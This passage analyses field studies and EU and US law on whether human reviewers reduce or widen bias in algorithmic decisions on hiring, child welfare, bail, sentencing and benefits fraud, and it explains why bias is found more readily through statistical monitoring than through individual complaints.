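Kaya and Bogers followed recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex from April 2023 to July 2025. The recruiters worked on 58,765 jobs and usually had to contact 15 to 25 candidates for each. The portal's recommender offered 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could go through this list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by hand.

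The table gives the ratio of women's to men's selection rates. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The "top candidates" are the people Jobindex would have contacted if it had taken candidates from the top of the AI's list until it had as many as the recruiter chose.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all jobs | 0.699 |
| AI's top candidates, jobs where the recruiter checked the list | 0.710 |
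| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list first | 0.854 |
| Of these, chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found afterwards by searching | 0.876 |

Recruiters who chose from the AI's list selected women and men more equally than the AI's own ranking would have. The ratio of selection rates was 0.791 for the recruiters, just under the four-fifths mark, and 0.710 for the AI's ranking. This comparison is the best test of oversight because both figures come from the same lists for the same jobs.

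Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI do better together than either does alone, since 0.854 is higher than 0.813. The evidence for this is weaker because recruiters chose which jobs to check the list for, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The AI's own ratios suggest that these jobs differed from the rest. If its ratio was 0.699 for all jobs and 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list, it must have been about 0.68 for the others. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives 0.66 and about 0.61. Recruiters therefore seem to have used the list more in fields where women already had a better chance of selection, which could explain much of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854. Jobindex could test this by hiding the list for a random sample of jobs.

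The mix of jobs also affects every figure in the table, because the ratio covers everyone with a CV online, qualified or not. Few women are electricians, so even a fair recruiter looking for electricians will contact few women. But the mix of jobs does not explain the whole gap. Among candidates whose CVs Jobindex classed under electrical work, recruiters contacted women at 0.59 times the rate for men. In childcare, where 64% of the CVs belong to women, the ratio was 0.73. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories.

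The recruiters probably weren't correcting the AI's bias deliberately, because the search results hid names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but that is difficult to achieve without seeing candidates' gender. They also suggest that the recommender learned its bias from the years before Jobindex hid these details. If so, the recruiters did better partly because they couldn't see information that had influenced earlier recruiters. Employers whose recruiters can see names may not get the same result.

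More attention to each candidate may have helped too. When recruiters had checked the list, the ratio was 0.734 among the candidates they saw in the search results, 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the ratios varied so much from month to month because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, but they did not test this. More equal shortlists did not seem to be worse, since candidates on them were very slightly more likely to reply positively.

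For the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the ratios rose over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to recruiters learning the recommender's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's own lists for those jobs also became more equal, and Jobindex never retrained the model, so some of the improvement must have come from changes in the jobs or the CVs.

### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

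When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. To help with this decision, the county's screening tool calculates a risk score for the family from official records. After the tool launched, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. Researchers therefore had a set of real cases in which they knew the tool was wrong, which most field studies lack.

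*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) uses the fault to test whether workers overrode bad scores. Workers took the scores into account but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Because they could override the tool, the fault did less harm. This is the best field evidence that reviewers can tell good advice from bad. According to the paper, call workers might behave differently with hypothetical calls in a laboratory than with a real allegation about a child.

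However, when the tool miscounted a family's past contact with child welfare, the workers could look up the correct history in the county's data system. Many biases can't be detected this way. If officials have watched poor families more closely, those families will have longer records, but a worker who checks the records will find that every entry is correct.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of decisions and interviews with the staff. If the county had followed the tool alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

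The interviews suggest how workers reduced the racial disparity. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions, perhaps because of unequal policing, a worker who ignores them will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. The researchers say that workers reduced the disparity whether or not they meant to.

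The 20-point figure is hypothetical, because the tool never made decisions alone, and it depends on the score at which the researchers assumed the county would investigate. The drop from 20 points to 9 also doesn't prove that the workers picked the right families. By Green and Chen's formula, workers whose own decisions were less unequal than the tool's would have narrowed its gap just by not always following it. The results from the technical fault make it more plausible that the workers did pick the right families, since those results came from workers at the same agency using the same tool.

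### Kentucky judges and lenient bail

In Kentucky, human discretion had the opposite effect. The state scores defendants awaiting trial on their risk of missing court or being arrested again. In 2011 it used a checklist of 12 questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending (seven points) or a previous felony conviction (one point). Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A new law that June recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Before then, judges could hear the risk level, but it came with no recommendation.

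*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared changes in decisions for defendants who scored below 14, and so received the new recommendation, with changes for those who scored 14 or above and did not. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants, but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. This opened a racial gap in rates that had been nearly the same before the law, at 31.2% for white defendants and 29.8% for Black defendants.

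Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been a gap even if judges had always followed the recommendation. Albright calculates that this gap would have been 3.3 points, but the actual gap was 9.3. Discretion nearly tripled the disparity that the tool alone would have produced in Kentucky, but roughly halved it in Allegheny County.

Albright found little sign that individual judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones. Most of the racial difference disappeared when she allowed the response to the recommendation to vary by judge. For every 10 percentage points more Black defendants a judge saw, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker, for defendants of both races. Judges in racially mixed areas may have expected more criticism for leniency and thought the recommendation gave them less political cover. The pattern could also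 reflect a difference between urban and rural areas, since it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for which counties are rural.

The racial results also call for some caution because Albright (2025), a revised version of the paper, concentrates on the overall effect of the recommendation and leaves race out of the main text. It still finds that judges responded to the recommendation, and estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the cut-off.

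According to the revised paper, a court officer telephoned the judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, summarised the case and gave the risk level. The judge decided in a few minutes, and needed only to give a reason such as "flight risk" to override the recommendation. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, though the law recommended it for all of them. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores and that nobody oversaw how they used them.

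Kentucky's judges are elected. Voters can see when a release goes wrong, but a needless detention never comes to light, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*. Albright suggests that the recommendation increased leniency because judges could now share the blame with the legislature. If that is right, the judges' oversight was limited by what they stood to lose, and a better explanation of the score would not have changed that. The score was already a sum of points from a short list of questions.

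### Age and race in Virginia's courts

Virginia's judges used their discretion to reduce one disparity but not another. In 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. The score was based on age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The state set the cut-off to identify the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. For these offenders, the judge's paperwork had a ticked box recommending an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because the usual sentence still complied with the state's guidelines.

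*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared how sentences changed after judges began receiving risk scores with how they changed for offenders who were not eligible for a score. The scores influenced judges. An offender just below the cut-off was 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than one just above it. But judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the offenders for whom the system recommended one.

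Young people reoffend more, so the score counted heavily against them. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It rose by 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, so the real judges had prevented most of the increase. They were following a long tradition that young people are less to blame for what they do, which the score did not take into account. They weren't correcting a statistical error, since the young defendants really were more likely to reoffend.

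The judges did nothing similar for Black defendants, who also had higher scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, though their data could not rule out a moderate increase in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most. This was partly because of the scores themselves and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

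The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), confirms that judges departed systematically from the recommendations, and finds no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In posts about the final results, Stevenson (2024) wrote that these departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants and shorter ones for young defendants. She thinks racial disparities stayed the same overall because judges had already been sentencing unequally before the scores were introduced. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which judges who used the scores gave low-risk offenders much less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

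"Judges" is a simplification here. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors, who could see the scores during negotiations, strongly influenced the sentences.

### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials manually reviewed the applications that a model had given the highest risk scores, but they received no information about why the model had picked them (Amnesty International, 2021, *Xenophobic Machines*). The tax authority began using this self-learning model in 2013 to score applications by the risk that they were incorrect or fraudulent. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score.

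An official in this position couldn't know that nationality had contributed to the flag, because she had only the family's file and the knowledge that the computer had marked it as suspicious. The review gave her a reason to look for mistakes, and complicated benefits applications often contained one, such as a missing signature. The authority then stopped payments and demanded money back, often a full year's benefit or more. Tens of thousands of families were caught up in the scandal, many went deeply into debt, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

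According to Amnesty, the manual review was not a meaningful check on the model. Officials who did not know the reason for a flag also could not explain it to the families. But Amnesty's report is a case history and does not compare error rates before and after review, so it can't establish how many wrong flags the officials cleared.

An accurate chart of the model's inputs would have shown the officials that it used nationality, but they might not have objected. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had also used applicants' nationality when investigating organised fraud, so some staff evidently thought it a valid reason for suspicion. The harsh repayments also had causes outside the model. The tax authority read the law as requiring families to repay everything even if they had made a small error, and the courts supported this reading until 2019. A reviewer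 who realised that a family had been honest but careless could therefore do little to reduce the repayment.

Amsterdam's Smart Check, by contrast, was a readable model, and its flags were still biased.

### Knowledge, time, authority and feedback

The table compares the conditions in which these reviewers worked. Any lessons from it are tentative because it covers only five cases, the researchers measured different things in each, and nobody varied one condition while keeping the others the same.

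| Reviewers and result | Knowledge beyond the score | Time | Authority to depart from the system | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobindex recruiters: smaller gap than the AI alone | The CV, without name or photo | Less per job in busy periods | Full; they could ignore the list | Candidates' replies, but rarely who got the job |
| Allegheny call workers: smaller gap than the tool alone | The allegation and the family's records | Enough to look up records | Considerable | Probably limited when they decided against investigating |
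| Kentucky judges: larger gap than the recommendation alone | A summary by telephone | A few minutes | Full, for a reason of a few words | Mostly on defendants they released |
| Virginia judges: helped the young, but not Black defendants | The case papers and a recommended sentence range | Probably more than in a bail call | Full, with no reason needed to refuse an alternative punishment | Mostly on offenders they spared prison |
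| Dutch benefits officials: no sign of correction | The family's file, but not the reason for the flag | Unclear | Little room for leniency under strict repayment rules | Unclear |

How much the overseers knew is the explanation that best fits the results. The Allegheny workers could compare the score with the records behind it, and Jobindex recruiters could read the CV. Kentucky's judges heard a short summary from someone else, and the Dutch officials lacked the one fact that would have alerted them. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, who copied biased advice closely, also had little other information.

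Time may matter mainly because it lets reviewers check the information available to them. A call worker with two minutes for each report would probably not have opened the records that revealed the wrong scores. The evidence from Kentucky, where judges decided quickly, fits this explanation, but those judges, unlike the call workers, were elected, so haste may not explain the difference between the two groups.

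The authority to override a recommendation was not enough to prevent bias. Kentucky's judges could override it with a couple of words, and the way they did so put Black defendants at a further disadvantage. If an agency makes overrides easier, its staff will do more of what they already tend to do. In Virginia this helped young defendants, because judges broadly agreed that youth should count in a person's favour. Judges apparently had no comparable agreement to help Black defendants with high scores.

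Feedback is the hardest condition to assess, because none of these reviewers saw all their results. The recruiters and call workers did fairly well without it. One-sided feedback may be worse than none if people learn from it to fear only the mistakes that become public. The Jobindex recruiters had little reason to fear publicity, since contacting an unsuitable candidate does not attract news coverage.

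The two systems also differed in how much disparity they would have produced on their own. Kentucky's recommendation favoured release for about 90% of defendants and would have produced a gap of only 3.3 points, so judges had much more room to widen the gap than to narrow it. In Allegheny County, the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 points, which almost any independent judgement might have reduced. The final gaps were nearly identical, at 9.3 points in Kentucky and 9 in Allegheny County, though they concern different decisions. The difference in initial disparity may partly explain why the call workers reduced the gap and the judges increased it.

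## Whether bias is found through single cases or through statistics

Researchers found the racial gaps in Allegheny County by comparing four years of decisions. A parent who challenged a single investigation could not have found those gaps, but might have shown that the county had the family's history wrong, an error no one could find from an average.

The law uses both single cases and statistics to find bias. It gives individuals the right to have a decision explained and to challenge it, and it sometimes requires organisations to count their decisions by group. Organisations can do this continuously, through outcome monitoring, or at one point in time, through an audit. Explanation and human oversight mostly work case by case, so their value against remaining bias depends on how much bias a single case can reveal.

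### The right to challenge an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

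The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid these duties by having someone else make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions.

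In the SCHUFA case, the court ruled that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Had it ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court relied on a German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because that finding is about many decisions, an applicant who wants to use the ruling may need to know how often a lender departs from the score, which she cannot learn from her own file.

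### What a company must explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given "equal weighting" to certain data about her and sent her a score, but the score indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the information the agency gave her was untrue.

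An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice required a less technical explanation. It held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from giving an explanation. The Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed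 the result. If the real profile differed from the one CK had received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

This standard is demanding in one respect, because an explanation of what the agency "actually applied" must be faithful. But a faithful explanation of one decision can still leave out any gap between groups.

Trade secrets can limit what the applicant sees, but they do not let the company withhold everything. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much to pass on. The ruling overrides an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. An authority could therefore examine other people's scores that CK may not see, though the judgment does not require it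 to compare groups.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

Under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, human oversight may have the odd effect of removing an applicant's right to an explanation, because a refusal may fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer really does weigh every file. Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online edition of the text, it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so a human decision-maker does not remove the right.

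| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores that play a determining role | Decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, if the person believes the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights is adverse |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, such as the bank |
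| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest the decision | Yes, when the company relies on a contract or consent | Not in Article 86 itself |

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. A legal analysis by AlgoSoc concludes that it therefore matters only when the GDPR gives no such right. It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says that the Act became generally applicable in August 2026, but that the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk start in December 2027, so people may have to wait until then to use Article 86.

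### How usable these rights are

The cases of OQ and CK show that people can use their rights under the GDPR, but that doing so can take years. OQ complained in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it, so she sued again. The Court of Justice gave its interpretation in February 2025 and left the Vienna court to finish the case. Few people would spend more than five years pursuing an explanation for a €10 phone contract. These two cases cannot show how many people request explanations without going to court, or how many receive useful ones.

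People also have to know that a system was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. It also found that the systems are opaque and that confused law leaves some people without redress. One of its examples is profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

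The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The committee wants stronger rules on automated decisions, a single AI regulator that monitors harms, and a duty to tell people when AI is used in ways that significantly affect them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this notice would include a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what the system is used for.

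These findings rest on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. They are good evidence of where the law leaves people without help, but they do not measure how often this happens. A new regulator would also need money and staff. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that when the committee questioned existing regulators in February 2026, they asked for more funding and closer cooperation. At least 13 of them already had some responsibility for AI.

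Even a well-run complaints office would be misled if some groups complained less than others. The lender wrongly flags 150 reliable borrowers in group A and 60 in group B. Suppose it refuses them all, and 4% of those in group A complain, compared with 10% in group B. The office receives six complaints from each group, so it sees no difference between them.

### Why a reviewer seldom sees the gap

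A reviewer sees many more cases than an applicant does, but usually still too few. Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of men and 24% of women for interview, and a recruiter handles 50 applications from each. The true gap is six percentage points, but the gap in her own files also depends on who happened to apply. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the observed gap away from the true one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n is the number of people from each group, it is:

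SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the recruiter's 50 men and 50 women, this gives:

SE = √[(0.30 × 0.70)/50 + (0.24 × 0.76)/50] = √0.007848 = 0.0886

The six-point gap is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.0886, or about 0.7 standard errors. By convention, researchers start to treat a gap as more than chance at about two. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the same calculation gives:

SE = √[(0.30 × 0.70)/5,000 + (0.24 × 0.76)/5,000] = √0.00007848 = 0.00886

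With 100 times as many people, the standard error is one-tenth as large. The gap is now about 6.8 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

| People from each group | Standard error (percentage points) | Six-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

In about one in five samples of 50 men and 50 women, the women would have the higher selection rate. The employer would need roughly 860 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the employer divides 10,000 applications evenly among 100 recruiters, each recruiter could work carefully and still have no good reason to suspect bias, although the pooled records would make it obvious.

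The same problem affects the four-fifths rule. A rate of 24% is exactly four-fifths of 30%, so this employer just meets the threshold. In the recruiter's sample, one would expect the system to select 15 men and 12 women. If it selects 11 women instead, the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.73 and the system appears to fail. If it selects 13, the ratio rises to 0.87. A ratio from a small sample means little unless the employer also reports how much chance could have affected it.

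Large gaps are easier to detect. The lender's false positive rates of 30% and 7.5% would differ by about three standard errors with only 50 reliable borrowers from each group. But the loan officer can't calculate these rates because she cannot tell which of the people she refused were reliable.

A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, but it does not show why a gap between men and women exists. They might have applied for different jobs, for example. An employer that finds a gap of 6.8 standard errors still has to compare similarly qualified candidates for the same jobs before it can tell how much of the gap is unfair.

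### When one case is enough

One case can reveal group bias if it exposes a rule that the system applies to everyone. Suppose a family in the Netherlands had learned that the benefits model raised its risk score because the applicant was not a Dutch citizen. The family would also have learned something important about how the model treated other non-Dutch applicants. Likewise, a rejected applicant who saw the lender's formula would find that it adds 12 points to the risk of anyone from a women's college.

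The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling could help in such cases. If a company uses an applicant's sex as an input, it might have to include what would have happened had she been a man when it explains how different data would have changed the result. But companies can choose which changes to describe, and are unlikely to volunteer that one. Describing it would also not reveal the effect of a proxy for sex, such as the college.

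A regulator or researcher who can run the model could change the college too, and test many pairs of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with language models. This can detect bias without data on the sex or ethnicity of real applicants. It shows how the model responds to a particular detail, but not how large the gap is among actual applicants.

### How outcome monitoring works

To monitor outcomes, the lender records the system's recommendation, the officer's final decision and the applicant's group in every case. At regular intervals it calculates each group's approval rate twice, once from the system's recommendations and once from the final decisions. Comparing the two shows whether officers are narrowing or widening the gap between groups. Green's proposal for government agencies includes a similar check on how staff override a tool.

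Approval rates can give an early warning of bias because a lender can compare them before learning who repays. If a system would approve 50% of group A and 80% of group B, but a loan officer overrides half of its flags in group B and none in group A, the approval rates become 50% and 90%. The ratio of group A's rate to group B's falls from 0.625 to 0.556. Comparing false positive rates, however, still requires repayment outcomes for people the system flagged.

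Small groups remain a problem even for a large organisation. If the employer with 5,000 men and 5,000 women splits each into ten equal subgroups, a six-point gap between one subgroup of men and the matching subgroup of women is only 2.1 standard errors. The employer also makes ten comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. It can combine several years of records, but the model or the applicants may have changed over that time.

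### New York's experience with compulsory audits

New York City has tried to make employers produce such statistics. Under Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which describes these rules on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

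The audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender, so *Null Compliance* calls them disparate impact audits instead of using the law's broader term, "bias audit". They need not show whether a tool screens out disabled applicants, and the conditions on the city's page set no maximum gap between groups. The law also requires an audit of the tool but not of the recruiters who use it. Their choices may be more equal than the tool's ranking, as they were at Jobindex.

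Few employers seem to have published audits at first. After the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from five companies through searches and tips from lawyers and auditors. This count was incomplete. Because the law covers only certain tools, an outsider may also be unable to tell whether an employer with no published audit ignored the law or had no tool that required one.

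The city was in a better position to find out, but it did not do enough. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". It also mentions problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department initiated little enforcement itself and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

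An authority that waits for complaints has the weakness of the case-by-case approach, even if the law it enforces is about statistics. A rejected candidate can notice a missing audit only if she suspects that the employer used a tool. New York's experience is a poor test of whether audits reduce bias, because enforcement was too weak, but it shows that requiring an audit is not enough to make one available.

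### Collecting data on protected groups

Organisations often object that they have no data on applicants' ethnicity or are not allowed to collect it. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats this as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, health and political opinions, but a bank needs some of this data to check for discrimination. Sex and age are not special categories, so the objection is weaker for them, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

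Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added in 2026, relaxes the restriction. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the new article extends this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The organisation must keep the data from other parties and delete it afterwards. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that it must set technical limits on reusing the data, pseudonymise it (replace names with codes), document who has access, and record why using it was strictly necessary.

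When the Omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies issued a joint opinion asking legislators to keep the "strictly necessary" test and define the scope clearly, according to the National Law Review. They had reason to be cautious, because a bank that knows applicants' ethnicity could misuse that information.

Some of the conditions may make monitoring awkward, however. A bank that deletes its data after correcting a bias will need new data to check whether the correction still works, and Amsterdam's pilot showed that a bias can reappear in a different form. The ban on access by other parties could also make it harder to use an independent auditor. Applicants may also decline to state their ethnicity, and if people from one group decline more often, the results will be misleading. Article 4a removes much of the excuse that checking is illegal, but it does not require anyone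 to check.

### Who chooses the measure

Another objection to relying on statistics is that someone has to decide what to count, so they are less neutral than they appear. A lender could accurately report equal precision across groups and call its system fair, even though the system would fail an equally accurate audit of approval rates. Leaving the choice of measure to individual loan officers would only hide it. The lender can at least state its measure before seeing the results and publish other measures alongside it, so that applicants and regulators can object.

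European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18283, a standard that could influence these choices. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, describes it as a set of concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. The standard covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. DIN planned to publish the English draft in November 2026.

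The standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording is sensible in that a useful system must treat some people differently, and someone has to specify which differences are acceptable. But it could also let the companies that make and use a system decide which gaps count as bias. A lender whose specification covers only equal precision, for example, might not treat unequal false positive rates as unwanted. The detailed requirements of the finished standard will determine whether it allows this.

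The choice could have legal consequences. DLA Piper explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. If prEN 18283 gets that status, a technical committee's decisions could affect what regulators accept as adequate bias management. The standards bodies approved a document on treating unwanted bias in 2024, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on their role in the AI Act, points out that it is only a technical specification.

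### Repairing individual decisions

An applicant cannot learn from statistics whether the lender should have approved her. If the false positive rate in group A were 7.5%, as it is in group B, the system would wrongly flag about 38 of group A's 500 reliable borrowers instead of 150. That is about 112 fewer people, but there is no way to calculate which of the 150 they are. Lowering the flag rate for future applicants would not help the people the lender has already refused.

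| | Challenging one decision | Measuring many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Can reveal | Wrong facts, missing circumstances or an improper input | Gaps in approval or error rates, including those that officers add |
| Usually misses | Gaps between groups and the effect of unfamiliar proxies | Which people received the wrong decision |
| Depends on | The person knowing about the system, getting a truthful explanation and having time to pursue it | Data on groups, enough cases, a suitable measure and sometimes outcomes for people refused |
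| Can correct | That person's decision | The model, the cut-off or the way staff use the system |

A lender that finds a gap between groups can use it to decide which files to reopen. It might invite everyone it refused in group A to supply new information, or run their applications through a corrected model and have an officer review those that now pass. It could also record appeal results for each group. If appeals from group A succeeded much more often than others, the lender would have reason to review similar refusals that nobody had contested. People who did not know a system had scored them could then get a new decision without complaining first.
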